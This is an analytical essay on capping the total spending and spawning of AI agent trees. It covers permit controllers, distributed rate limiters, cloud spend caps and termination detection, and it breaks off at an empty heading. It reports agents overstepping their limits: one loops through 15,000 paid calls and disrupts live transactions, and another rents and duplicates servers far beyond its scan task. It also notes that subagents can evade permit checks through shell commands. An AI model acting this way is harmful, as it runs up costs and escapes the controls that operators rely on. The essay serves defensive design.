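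Let U be the largest number of nodes that will ever exist, including those that leave. The argument runs as follows:

1. The proof assigns each stored package a stretch of the tree below it, with a length in proportion to the package's size.
2. Stretches that belong to packages of the same size never overlap. The method creates a new package only after a request has found none of that size at a suitable distance.
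3. The tree has at most U nodes, so it has room for only a limited number of packages of each size. Korman and Kutten space the packages so that all those of one size together hold at most W/2 divided by the number of sizes. Adding up all the sizes gives at most W/2.
4. A node may also keep permits that have arrived for its own use. The method limits these to W/(2U) per node, which gives at most another W/2.
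5. The root refuses a request when it has too few permits left for the package that the request needs. Even counting those, no more than W permits are unused, so the tree gets at least M − W.

The upper limit is easy to prove because the root starts with M permits, and the nodes only move them, split packages of them or use them up.

After the first refusal, the root sends a message to the whole tree, and every node that has received it refuses later requests itself. If an agent kept asking for subagents after the limit was reached, its requests would therefore no longer go to the root.

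### The message bound, and the price of low waste

For the version with bins, the number of messages is at most

O(N · log²N · log(M/(W+1))).

N is the number of nodes that ever belong to the tree, log²N is the square of the logarithm of N, M is the limit, and W is the permitted waste. The 1 prevents division by zero when W is zero. The O means that the true number is at most some constant times the formula, so the formula shows how the number grows, not its exact value. Korman and Kutten's version never needs more than this, up to a constant factor, even though it allows more kinds of change, but its messages are somewhat longer.

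In Korman and Kutten's analysis, one factor of log N arises because a permit can belong to one package of each size on its way down, and there are about log N sizes. The other factor comes from the spacing in step 3, because packages have to be further apart when more sizes share the permitted waste.

The last factor depends on how the controller handles unused permits. A single run sends a number of messages proportional to M/W, which is large when W is small. The controller therefore works in rounds, each of which may leave up to half of its permits unused. When a round would have to refuse a request, the controller counts the unused permits, clears the stores and starts a new round with those permits. With 1,000 permits, at most 500 remain after the first round, at most 250 after the second, and so on.

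For M = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, the factor is:

| Permitted waste, W | Permits granted before refusals can be final | log₂(1,000/(W+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 499 | At least 501 | 1.0 |
| 99 | At least 901 | 3.3 |
| 9 | At least 991 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Accepting up to 499 unused permits makes the bound a tenth of what it is when all 1,000 permits are guaranteed. Guaranteeing 901 permits makes it about a third. To guarantee every permit, Korman and Kutten first run the controller with W = 1. If one permit is left over, they use the simple controller to deliver it.

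### Whether a controller could use fewer messages

The known protocols use about as few messages as possible. Bulánek, Koucký and Saks (2012) proved this in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Online Labeling Problem*, using Emek and Korman's earlier result, which linked the controller to a problem about keeping items in order.

In that problem, items arrive one at a time and go into a row of slots in sorted order. If there is no free slot where a new item belongs, some of the existing items have to move. Emek and Korman showed that an efficient controller would give an efficient way to place the items, so a lower bound on the work of placing them also applies to the controller.

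Bulánek and colleagues proved that placing n items can require on the order of n·log²n moves when the number of slots is a fixed multiple of n. A controller that may waste a fixed fraction of its permits therefore needs on the order of n·log²n messages in the worst case, which existing protocols achieve. Some of the extra messages needed to keep waste low are also unavoidable, because every controller needs at least on the order of N·log(M/(W+1)) messages.

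A controller that makes random choices might still save a factor of log n. Bulánek, Koucký and Saks proved a lower bound of only n·log n for randomized methods in *On Randomized Online Labeling with Polynomially Many Labels*.

### Permits for subagents

The controller works only if events can be delayed until a permit arrives. Korman and Kutten had to defend this assumption for computer networks, where machines may join or leave without permission. Agent software can easily satisfy it, because subagents start through tool calls, which the software can hold until then. The assumption fails if an agent can start another without a permit. For example, a subagent can use shell commands to open a second Claude Code session.

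A permit also counts as used if the spawn fails. If the model service rejects 50 of 1,000 permitted subagents, only 950 run, even with W = 0. The software could reuse such a permit only if it had confirmed that the first attempt never started.

Crashes are a more serious problem. Korman and Kutten assume that a departing node hands over its data in an orderly way and that no messages get lost. They leave out sudden crashes and argue that these matter less in networks where most changes are deliberate. That seems too optimistic for agent trees, where programs run out of memory and users close sessions mid-task.

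A crash can't push the total over the limit, because nobody can use the permits it destroys. Restoring an old copy of the node could bring used permits back, though, as with the bounded counter. A crash can also break the guarantee on waste. With M = 100 and W = 10, the tree should get at least 90 permits if the controller refuses any request. If an agent crashes while it stores 16 permits, the total could be as low as 74.

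A crash can also block other agents. To keep simultaneous requests from interfering, Korman and Kutten let each request lock every node it passes on the way up. Other requests wait at a locked node in order of arrival. After delivering the permit, the request goes back up and then down again to release the locks. The locks can't cause a deadlock while all nodes work, since requests take them only on the way up. But if a node fails while a request holds locks, the nodes above it may stay locked forever.

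The protocol assumes that the root never leaves the tree. In an agent tree, the software that runs the tree should therefore hold the root's permits and record them on disk, so that they don't disappear when the first agent stops.

The controller can also help with a concurrency limit, even though permits are never returned. Korman and Kutten use it to keep every node informed of the approximate size of the tree. Suppose the software counts 100 agents and then allows at most 50 arrivals and departures before the next count. Until then, the tree has between 50 and 150 agents, so the count is never off by more than a factor of two. An operator could adapt this to enforce a limit of 100 agents at once. If a count finds 80 agents, the software issues 20 permits and counts again when they run out.

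### What happens in a shallow tree

N·log²N is much smaller than n·M for long chains, but agent trees aren't long chains. In a tree with three levels below the root, the simple controller needs at most three messages up and three down per request, so a thousand permits take at most 6,000 messages, however many agents there are.

For the full tree of 156 agents from the first section, the bound without its constant is N·log²N, or about 8,300, even with W = 499. With W = 0, it is about 82,500. Because the constant is unknown, these figures can't be used as predictions, but they give no reason to expect a saving.

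Korman and Kutten's exact rules settle the matter for this example. The distance at which the method starts to use larger packages depends on a spacing constant,

ψ = 4 · ⌈log U + 2⌉ · max(⌈U/W⌉, 1),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With U = 156 and W = 499, this gives ψ = 4 × 10 × 1 = 40. Any node within 2ψ = 80 links of the root gets the smallest package, which here contains one permit. In a tree three levels deep, every permit therefore travels separately from the root, exactly as in the simple controller. The elaborate method would make no difference until the tree was more than 80 levels deep.

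The locks would even make it slower. A request from the third level keeps the root locked for six link crossings, while it travels down, comes back up and starts its last trip down. At a millisecond per crossing, the root could serve about 170 such requests a second.

### One central counter

Agents can usually contact a counter directly instead of passing messages through their parents, so each request takes one message to the counter and one back, whatever the agent's depth in the tree. If the counter updates atomically, it also causes no overshoot or waste.

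A round trip within a data centre takes around a millisecond, while a model request takes seconds. Even across a continent, where a round trip takes about 80 milliseconds, the check would lengthen a three-minute subagent run by less than 0.05%. The 4,000 subagents that a Claude Code session could start in a night would wait a little over five minutes in total.

A single counter is therefore the better choice for a tree of hundreds of agents under one operator. It is also much easier to build correctly, and the operator can easily see how many permits remain.

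Keeping the counter available when a server fails makes each change slower, because several servers have to agree on it. At the rates that Bailis and colleagues calculated, two servers in one data centre could keep up with at most 11,250 agents that each make one tool call every ten seconds. Servers in Virginia and Oregon could keep up with about 120 such agents, unless the software combined several requests into one change.

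A central counter also works poorly for very frequent events. If each script started by the agents makes 1,000 database writes a second, and each write waits a millisecond for its permit, the scripts spend all their time waiting. Stored permits would reduce this waiting and, like escrow, let agents continue for a while after losing contact with the counter.

Separate operators may not want to depend on a counter that one of them runs. The resource controller doesn't solve this problem, because all its permits come from a single root and every node has to follow the rules.

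When a counter is too slow or too often unreachable, it can hand out permits in small batches. Korman and Kutten's method also does this in a shallow tree if the permitted waste, W, is large enough. For a cap of 10,000 tool calls, 156 agents and W = 5,000, its formula gives batches of 16, so an agent contacts the root once every 16 calls. When the root runs out and refuses an agent, the other 155 may still hold up to 15 permits each, or 2,325 in all. A further round can collect these and hand them out again, except any lost in a crash.

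## Distributed rate limiters: overshoot from out-of-date counts

When an agent tree sends requests through gateways in several regions, each gateway can also admit requests using its own count and update the others afterwards. Requests then don't wait for a distant counter, and no region holds allowance that another needs, but every gateway works from an out-of-date total. This method comes from rate limiting, which restricts requests per second or per minute. Briefly exceeding a rate is often harmless, but a tree that exceeds a total limit stays over it.

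### The token bucket

A common rate limiter is the token bucket. Its tokens are permissions to make a request and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that models process. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, describes what the software does when a request arrives:

1. It multiplies the time since the last update by r and adds that many tokens, discarding any above b.
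2. If the bucket has a token, the software removes it and admits the request.
3. If not, it refuses the request.

In any period of t seconds, the bucket therefore admits at most

b + r·t

requests, because it starts the period with at most b tokens and gains at most r·t more. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, gives the same rule for bytes of network traffic. With b = 100 and r = 20, an agent tree can make at most 300 requests in ten seconds. In a day it can make about 1.7 million, so a rate limit does little to contain a job that runs for a long time.

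Some limiters instead count requests in fixed windows, such as calendar minutes, and reset the count for each one. As Guan notes, this allows double the limit around the boundary between two windows. With a limit of 1,000 a minute, a tree could make 1,000 requests in the last second of one minute and another 1,000 in the first second of the next.

### Separate buckets in ten places

If n gateways each have their own bucket, together they admit up to n·b + n·r·t requests. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a company with ten data centres that wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If each centre's limit is 100 Mbps, the service can use 1,000 Mbps. Lowering each limit to 10 Mbps keeps the total within 100 Mbps, but the service can then use its full allowance only when demand is spread perfectly evenly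 across the centres.

Raghavan and colleagues measured this waste with ten servers across North America and a total limit of 5 Mbps. After 30 seconds, they moved all the demand to four of the servers. Each server had a tenth of the limit, so those four could send only 2 Mbps between them, and the other six servers' 3 Mbps went unused.

### Three designs from 2007

Raghavan and colleagues wanted a group of limiters to behave like one shared token bucket. They recognised that no design could do this perfectly, because a limiter can't react to demand elsewhere until it receives data about that demand.

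The limiters exchange estimates by gossip. At the end of each short interval, every limiter sends its latest estimates to a few others chosen at random, which pass them on in turn. With three random contacts each, 490 limiters send 1,470 messages per interval, compared with about 240,000 if every limiter contacted all the others directly.

In the first design, the global token bucket, each limiter has a bucket that refills at the full global rate. The limiter removes tokens for its own traffic and for the estimated traffic at the other limiters, based on their last reports.

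The second design, global random drop, has no bucket. Each limiter estimates total demand and discards packets (small units of network data) with probability

(demand − limit) / demand.

If demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10, every limiter discards a fifth of its packets.

The third, flow proportional share, gives each limiter a bucket with a share of the global rate and keeps adjusting the shares. It relies on TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, in which each connection, or flow, speeds up until the network discards some of its packets and then slows down. A limiter divides its current rate by the speed of its fastest flow to estimate how many full-speed flows it is serving, and its share is proportional to that number. If two limiters share a global rate of 10 Mbps, one with seven such flows gets 7 Mbps and one with three gets 3 Mbps.

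These shares resemble a quota divided in advance, but they can briefly add up to more than the limit. Suppose two limiters, each with five flows, share a 10 Mbps limit, and ten more flows arrive at the first. Without smoothing, the first limiter immediately raises its share from 5 to 7.5 Mbps. The second stays at 5 Mbps until it receives the updated count and drops to 2.5. Before that, the two together allow 12.5 Mbps. The demarcation protocol prevents this by lowering one limit before raising the other, but this means a site has to wait for extra allowance.

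### How accurate and how fair the designs were

In the main test, two limiters together enforced a 10 Mbps limit on ten flows, three at one limiter and seven at the other. A round trip between them took 40 milliseconds, and they updated their estimates every 50 milliseconds. All three designs kept to about 10 Mbps over whole seconds. Over tenths of a second, the first two were bursty, while flow proportional share closely matched a single central bucket.

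Raghavan and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when all flows get the same speed. The global token bucket scored about 0.7, the same as if seven of ten flows shared the bandwidth equally and three got nothing. Global random drop scored close to 1, better than a central bucket, and flow proportional share did at least about as well as the central bucket.

The designs differed more as the number of limiters grew. With a limit of 50 Mbps, global random drop failed to keep total traffic within the limit once there were more than 50 limiters, and sending more messages between them didn't help. Flow proportional share still kept to the limit with 490 limiters, the most the test equipment could run. It uses the number of flows at each limiter, which changes more slowly than the traffic itself, so out-of-date reports cause less error.

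The paper says the messages use less than 3 percent of the traffic limit, but this figure seems to come from confusing bytes with bits. The paper elsewhere gives a rate of 23 kilobits per second per limiter. At that rate, 490 limiters would send about 11 megabits per second, or 23 percent of the limit.

Torre, Chang and Wang, in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, rebuilt the designs and repeated the two-limiter test. They reproduced the unfairness of the global token bucket and the stability of flow proportional share, but their version of global random drop peaked near 20 Mbps, twice the 10 Mbps limit. They attributed this to delayed messages and smoothed estimates. If each new measurement counts for a tenth of the estimate, the estimate reflects only about half of a sudden increase after seven measurements. They had to start discarding packets at 90 percent of the limit and discard more than the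 formula required, and the total still settled at around 10.4 Mbps.

For an agent tree, flow proportional share would need a substitute for TCP flows. The number of active agents behind each gateway might work, since it also changes more slowly than the number of requests.

### How far a total can be exceeded

Suppose n limiters enforce a total limit of L requests. Each admits at most r requests a second, and its count of the others' requests is at most Δ seconds out of date.

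1. At some moment the true total reaches L.
2. Within Δ seconds, every limiter has heard of all the requests admitted up to that moment. Its own figure is then at least L, and it refuses everything.
3. Until then, each limiter can admit at most r·Δ more requests.

Therefore

overshoot ≤ n·r·Δ.

If 50 limiters each admit 20 requests a second and their counts arrive half a second late, the overshoot is at most 50 × 20 × 0.5 = 500 requests.

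The exact maximum is slightly lower, at (n − 1)·r·Δ, or 490. When the last limiter admits a request, its own count is up to date, so it can be missing only what the other 49 admitted in the last half second. For a single limiter the formula gives zero, as it should for a central counter.

If token buckets enforce each limiter's rate, they can also release saved tokens during the delay. If each bucket holds up to 20 tokens, each limiter can admit 20 + 10 = 30 requests in the half second, and the bound rises to 1,500.

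As with Anthropic's session budgets, the possible overshoot doesn't depend on the limit, and an operator can subtract it from the limit in advance.

Slowing down near the limit wastes less. Suppose each of the 50 limiters cuts its rate from 20 requests a second to 2 when its count comes within 500 of the limit. At most 500 more requests can pass before all the limiters have slowed down, so the total at that point is no higher than the limit. After that, the overshoot is at most 50 × 2 × 0.5 = 50 requests. However, the last 500 requests may take five seconds instead of half a second.

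In these formulas, n·r is the most requests the whole tree can make per second. If 156 agents each make a model request every ten seconds, the tree makes 15.6 requests a second, and a half-second delay allows an overshoot of only about 8. Scripts are more dangerous because they can make requests much faster. Twenty scripts that each make 1,000 database writes a second could exceed a write limit by 10,000 in the same half second.

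When the limit is on spending, the delay also includes the time the request takes, because its cost is unknown until the model has finished. If each request takes 8 seconds, the total delay is 8.5 seconds, and the 156 agents could make about 133 requests that the limit should have stopped. Reservations would reduce this number, but faster messages between gateways would barely change it.

### When the tree grows or messages go missing

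The bound assumes that n and r are fixed, but an agent tree may be able to increase both. If each agent's software contains its own limiter, every new subagent adds one, so there is no bound unless the number of limiters is capped. If the 50 limiters became 500 before notice of the limit arrived, the bound would be 5,000.

A new limiter that starts counting from zero causes a worse problem, because it can admit requests even after all the others have stopped. At 20 requests a second, it could admit 10 in the half second before it received the true total. A tree that kept starting subagents could therefore exceed the limit by another 10 requests each time, indefinitely. To prevent this, a new limiter must refuse all requests until it has received the current total.

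With a fixed set of gateways, more agents can still raise r. If a gateway has no rate limit of its own, ten times as many agents can produce ten times the overshoot.

If each message gives a limiter's running total, losing one only delays the update until the next message arrives. For example, if limiters send updates every 100 milliseconds and up to three in a row are lost, the delay grows from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and the bound from 500 to 800. But if each message contains only the requests since the previous one, the other limiters never count the requests in a lost message.

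If the limiters lose contact altogether, Δ has no maximum. Raghavan and colleagues point out that n disconnected limiters could together allow n times the global rate. They have each limiter lower its limit as it loses contact with others, down to 1/n of the global rate.

A total needs a different fallback, because the limiters have already used part of it. Suppose 50 limiters have admitted 90,000 of 100,000 requests when they lose contact. Each could admit all of the remaining 10,000, so they should divide it into shares of 200. But they have to detect the failure quickly. At 20 requests a second, a limiter that takes 30 seconds to detect it may already have admitted 600. If all 50 do that, the total ends up 20,000 over the limit.

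### Excess that later refusals can repay

A limiter can compensate after traffic exceeds the allowed rate. ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* describes how the data company Databricks does this. Programs that use the limiter admit requests without checking with the server first, and report their counts about every 100 milliseconds. The server replies with which kinds of request to refuse and for how long. At first, the server calculated the fraction to refuse with the same formula as global random drop. Databricks later switched to a token bucket whose balance can fall below zero.

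Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests a second and 500 too many get through. The balance falls to −500, and the limiter refuses requests for half a second, until the balance refills to zero. After that, the average is back within the limit. The zae-limiter library also lets the balance go negative and calls the shortfall "debt".

A limit on a total is like a token bucket that never refills, so if the balance falls below zero, it stays there. If a tree makes 10,500 paid requests under a limit of 10,000, the balance is −500, and refusing every later request only keeps the excess from growing.

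Databricks accepts an overshoot of about 5 percent because the services behind its limiter can tolerate it. According to ByteByteGo, a system in which every excess request costs real money would need a different design. Guan also prefers a limiter that keeps working with imperfect counts, but for requests that users can delay or retry without affecting the outcome. Requests that pay an invoice or change a live system usually can't be delayed or retried so safely.

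Refusing later requests to offset an overshoot also corrects only the average rate. If a database crashes at 1,200 requests a second, refusing requests afterwards doesn't undo the crash. And if an agent tree finishes its work before the bucket has refilled, the limiter never fully offsets the excess.

In Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway, a tree that exceeds its monthly token quota gets no more tokens until the next month, when the count resets. An operator could recover the excess by lowering the next month's quota, but the gateway doesn't do this automatically.

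### Token limits on commercial gateways

Gateway makers document these trade-offs, but the worst case is easy to miss. Google Cloud's *LLMTokenQuota policy* describes token quotas in Apigee, a gateway that can sit between agents and models. By default, each node (a server that handles requests) keeps its own count, so a quota of 10 million tokens can let through 40 million across four nodes.

Operators can switch on a central counter that covers all nodes, including those in other regions. By default, the nodes synchronise with it every 10 seconds, which is also the shortest nonzero interval Google allows. If a node sends its count and fetches the total at the same moment, a new request on one node can take almost 20 seconds to appear in another node's total, because the first node may take up to 10 seconds to send its count and the second up to 10 more to fetch the total.

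Operators can also make nodes synchronise after a set number of requests. With a setting of 5, each node can admit at most five requests between one synchronisation and the next, however fast they arrive. If synchronising is quick, n nodes then exceed the limit by fewer than 5n requests. The table assumes four nodes that each admit up to 20 requests a second:

| Apigee setting | Most that the nodes can admit over the limit |
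|---|---|
| Separate counts (default) | Three times the limit |
| Central counter, every 10 seconds | About 1,600 requests |
| Central counter, every 5 requests | 19 requests |
| Central counter, updated with every check | None, if the cost is known in advance |

Google recommends the last setting when no call may exceed the quota. Even this setting isn't enough for token quotas, because Apigee takes the number of tokens from the model's response and so doesn't count requests still in flight.

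Microsoft acknowledges the same problem with simultaneous requests. Its gateway can estimate the input tokens in advance but not the length of the answer. It also counts tokens separately at each regional gateway and never adds the counts together, even for monthly quotas, so a tree that can reach gateways in three regions has three quotas.

Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* explains that rate limits apply separately in each region, while call quotas use one counter for all regions. An operator could use a call quota to limit tokens indirectly. If each call can use at most 50,000 tokens, a quota of 10,000 calls allows at most 500 million tokens. However, Microsoft warns that if the gateway's servers restart, the gateway may briefly continue to accept calls after the quota is reached.

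The gateway company Unkey changed its design in 2026. In the version it documented that May, a region reported heavy use to the others only after it had refused a request. Under a limit of 1,000 requests a minute, if a caller spread its requests evenly over five regions, each region could admit 1,000, or 5,000 in total, before any of them refused one.

By July, according to Unkey's *Rate limiting*, regions were sharing their counts before any of them had refused a request. But they share only counts high enough to matter elsewhere, so a caller that makes a few requests in each of many regions may still go unnoticed. Unkey also says that bursts across regions can get through before the counts arrive. It accepts this because its first priority is to decide every request from local memory, without waiting for another region.

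## Cloud and API spending caps: overshoot from late metering

Cloud companies and model providers also offer spending caps on a whole account, or on a project within it. A cap can cover agents that the agent software has lost track of, because it counts everything charged to the account or project. But the total it uses may be minutes or hours out of date, whereas the totals in the previous section's gateways were usually only seconds out of date.

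### $50,000 in under an hour

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company, Mandiant. A financial-services provider used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, a figure that Pogorelec (2026) also reported in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. No attacker was involved, but the agent could write to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

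Churchill doesn't name the company, the model or the service that charged for the calls, and doesn't say whether the account had a cap. The calls cost about $3.33 each, as much as a Claude Fable 5.2 request with over 400,000 tokens of input. This single agent made about 250 calls a minute, so it was probably making many in parallel. If each call took 20 seconds, about 83 were running at any moment.

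### From a request to a refusal

An account-level cap usually depends on a chain of steps:

1. The server that handles a request records the usage, such as the number of tokens.
2. The billing system collects these records from many servers and adds them up for each project.
3. It applies prices, and sometimes discounts and credits.
4. It compares the total with the cap.
5. If the total is too high, it instructs the servers to refuse new requests.

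Requests keep running during all five steps. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs typically take up to a day to appear in billing reports, and sometimes longer. Google therefore enforces its caps on AI services using quick estimates based on list prices. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says these caps trigger within minutes. The estimates leave out discounts, so customers with discounts reach the cap before their actual spending does, as also happens with Anthropic's session budgets.

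A program that handles every request can avoid most of the metering delay. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that tracks each developer's spending and refuses the next request once the developer has passed the cap. The gateway uses its own cost estimates instead of waiting for the provider's bill.

If the price is known in advance, the software can refuse a request that would exceed the spending limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this for its quantum computing service, where the price of a task depends on how many times it repeats a measurement.

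### Alerts don't stop requests

Many settings labelled "budget" only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. Google Cloud offers the same choice between alerts-only budgets and spend caps.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who found a forgotten API key and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The customer's budget of about $7 didn't stop the requests, presumably because it only sent alerts.

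Even an alert sent without delay may leave too little time to react. Google sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 percent of a spend cap. With a $5,000 cap, the accounting agent would have gone from 50 to 100 percent of it in three minutes.

AWS spending alerts have often arrived after the money was spent. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS billing data can be 24 hours old, and that AWS Budgets, its standard budgeting tool, relies on that data. In one case, an operator asked an agent to scan a small hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers and repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

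That agent spent only about $4.50 a minute on average. A ten-minute lag would have allowed about $45 of spending, but with a day's lag the whole bill could build up before a budget limit triggered. AWS logs the start of a new server within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on that event instead of on its cost. It also recommends blocking expensive types of server in advance, which needs no billing data.

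### Four providers' caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps in July 2026, and AWS announced spend limits in September. OpenAI had offered hard limits earlier. One user recalled in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, that these limits usually stopped requests slightly above the set amount before OpenAI removed them. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* dates the return of OpenAI's hard limits to 22 July 2026.

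| Provider | What one cap covers | What stops | Documented delay | Who pays the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | New use of that service | "Within minutes" for AI services | Customer |
| AWS | One project | All the project's resources | None given | Apparently AWS, at least in part |
| OpenAI | An organisation or a project | API requests | "Not instantaneous" | Not stated |
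| Anthropic | An organisation or a workspace | API requests | None given | Not stated |

Google's caps are the narrowest and cover only four services, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. An operator whose agent tree uses both in three projects needs six caps, because no single cap covers the whole tree. At $500 each, the caps allow $3,000 in total. After a cap is reached, in-flight requests still finish, and fixed charges such as storage continue.

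If somebody lifts an enforced Google cap, it won't protect the project again that month unless they also raise the amount. Google added automatic monthly resets when it made the caps generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

AWS stops much more, saying that it pauses a project and all its resources when the project reaches its limit, and permanently deletes the project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. The feature is available only to a limited number of customers. They can also choose earlier measures, such as blocking new resources about seven days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, but AWS would not have that much warning of a loop that spends $50,000 in an hour.

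AWS describes the spend limit as "the most you'll pay per month". To restart a paused project, the customer must set a new limit that also covers "any usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS absorbs at least some of the excess. If so, the bill can stay within the limit even when usage exceeds it. AWS gives no figure for the metering delay, but it calls spend limits a type of AWS Budgets, so they may rely on the same late data. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 1 December AWS also announced spending limits for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

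OpenAI says that spending can "slightly exceed" a hard limit while its servers are receiving the update. It also allows a monthly limit on each API key, according to its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. If an operator gives every agent tree its own key, the key's limit comes close to a total limit on that tree's model requests.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions in Claude Managed Agents. This gap affects agent trees in particular. The organisation's own limit does count that usage, so an operator who runs many sessions should set the overall cap there.

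### Rate times lag

The bound for delayed counts from the previous section also works with money in place of requests. Let B be the cap, r the highest rate of spending, L the metering lag, and F the cost of requests in flight when refusals begin. L includes the time the refusal takes to reach every server. Then

final total ≤ B + r·L + F.

In the accounting case, the loop spent $50,000 in less than an hour, which is somewhat more than $833 a minute. At $833 a minute, a ten-minute metering lag would allow about $8,300 of spending beyond the cap. The 83 calls in flight would add only about $280, so the lag matters far more here than the unfinished requests.

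The table shows how a $1,000 cap would have worked in this case, assuming the agent spent at a steady rate for an hour. The table leaves out requests in flight.

| Metering lag | Spending over the cap | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $833 | About $1,800 |
| 10 minutes | $8,330 | About $9,300 |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | About $26,000 |
| 1 hour | $49,000 | $50,000 |
| 24 hours | $49,000 | $50,000 |

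In the last two rows, the cap would have triggered only after the loop was over.

The lags in the table are assumptions, because Churchill doesn't say which provider charged for the calls. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google gives an approximate delay of ten minutes for caps on the Gemini API and holds users responsible for the overage. Because that delay is approximate and not a maximum, the bound for the Gemini API is also only an estimate. None of the other providers in the comparison gives a figure for its delay.

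Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below their absolute limit. This works for ordinary spending, since a tree that spends $2 a minute exceeds its cap by about $20 in ten minutes. But a tree that spends $833 a minute would spend about $8,300 in that time, so an operator with an absolute limit of $5,000 would exceed it even with a cap of zero. The operator would also have to keep spending under $500 a minute.

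### How rate limits reduce the overshoot

Providers already limit how fast customers can use their models, which restricts r. In Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organisation can use 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2. At list prices, the input tokens cost $4 and the output tokens cost $4, for a total of $8 a minute. In the highest standard tier the total is $64 a minute, so a ten-minute lag would allow about $640 of spending.

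That is far less than in the accounting case, but the restriction has gaps. Each model has its own limit, so a tree that uses several models can spend more. Anthropic also doesn't count input read from the cache towards these limits, although customers pay a reduced price for it. If that price is a tenth of the normal one and each request rereads 80,000 cached tokens, the highest tier's maximum of 13,000 requests a minute for this model would cost about $830 a minute.

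As with any rate limit, the total also keeps growing: at $64 a minute, a tree can spend about $92,000 in a day.

Anthropic caps monthly spending on its standard tiers at $500, $1,000 and $200,000. The $500 cap could have stopped the accounting agent early, depending on the metering lag, but the $200,000 cap would have let it spend the full $50,000. Customers in that tier would need to set their own lower limit to prevent this.

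A limit on the number of calls would have avoided the pricing delay. Churchill suggests a limit that halts the agent before its next billable call and alerts a person, for example at the 200th call. At $3.33 a call, that would have cost about $670. The right limit depends on the job, since a large reconciliation might need thousands of calls.

### Should hard caps be the default?

*We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that services which charge by usage should, by default, refuse requests above a set amount. Coding agents make it much easier to start programs that cost money, and a warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box that makes them responsible for later charges.

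Businesses may object that a cap could shut down a service their customers depend on. Willison replies that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000. That is plausible for a small company, but it isn't always true. Suppose an online shop makes $1,500 an hour, and a cap shuts it down from midnight until someone raises the cap at eight in the morning. The shop loses $12,000. If the cause was a busy sale that would have added $2,000 to the cloud bill, the shop is $10,000 worse off than it would have been without the cap.

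OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt production traffic. AWS calls reaching a limit "a disruptive experience" and intends its limits mainly for experiments and learning. It rejects limits below a conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, so that normal variation is unlikely to trigger them. *The Sky’s the Limit* (2023) supports spending limits on AWS but says they must be opt-in, and suggests they could expire so that nobody accidentally leaves one in place after an experiment.

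Caps can also block legitimate use. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini API user reported 15 hours of refusals while the usage page showed only ¥9,089. An attacker with a stolen key could also shut down a service by spending up to its cap.

The better default depends on which customers are likely to overlook the setting. A hobbyist who doesn't know about an optional cap could face an $18,000 bill, while stopping a hobby project does almost no harm. A business with a lot of revenue at stake is more likely to have somebody who reads the billing settings and can tick the box. Willison's proposal therefore seems right for new accounts. Adding a cap to existing business accounts without asking would be much riskier, because their owners have had no reason to check for one.

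A company can avoid much of this conflict by running its agents in a separate project from the services its customers use, so that a hard cap on the agents' project doesn't shut those services down. Cutting off the accounting agent would have delayed some ledger corrections, but the delay would very likely have cost far less than $50,000.

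## Termination detection: knowing when a whole tree has stopped

When a tree reaches its cap, or an operator orders it to stop, some of its agents may still be working and others may be about to start. Until they have all finished, the bill can still grow, and it may not be safe to give the tree's unused allowance to another job.

A program can't establish this by looking at each agent once. Suppose it checks two agents in turn:

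1. The program checks agent A, which is idle.
2. Agent B sends A a question and finishes its own work.
3. The program checks B, which is now idle too.

The program has recorded both agents as idle, but A is about to start on B's question. If B had started a new subagent instead, the program would have missed it, because the subagent wasn't on its list. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) gives two conditions that must hold at the same moment: every process is idle, and no message is in transit.

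*Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called Four Counters, which detects termination by counting messages. Once idle, each process reports how many messages it has sent and received. If the total sent and the total received differ, a message may still be in transit. The totals can also match while a message is in transit. If a process sends a message after reporting, and the receiver gets it before reporting, the totals include only the receipt. That extra receipt can offset the missing receipt of another message that is still in transit. The root therefore collects both totals twice and declares the tree finished only if all four numbers are equal.

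### What a wrong answer costs

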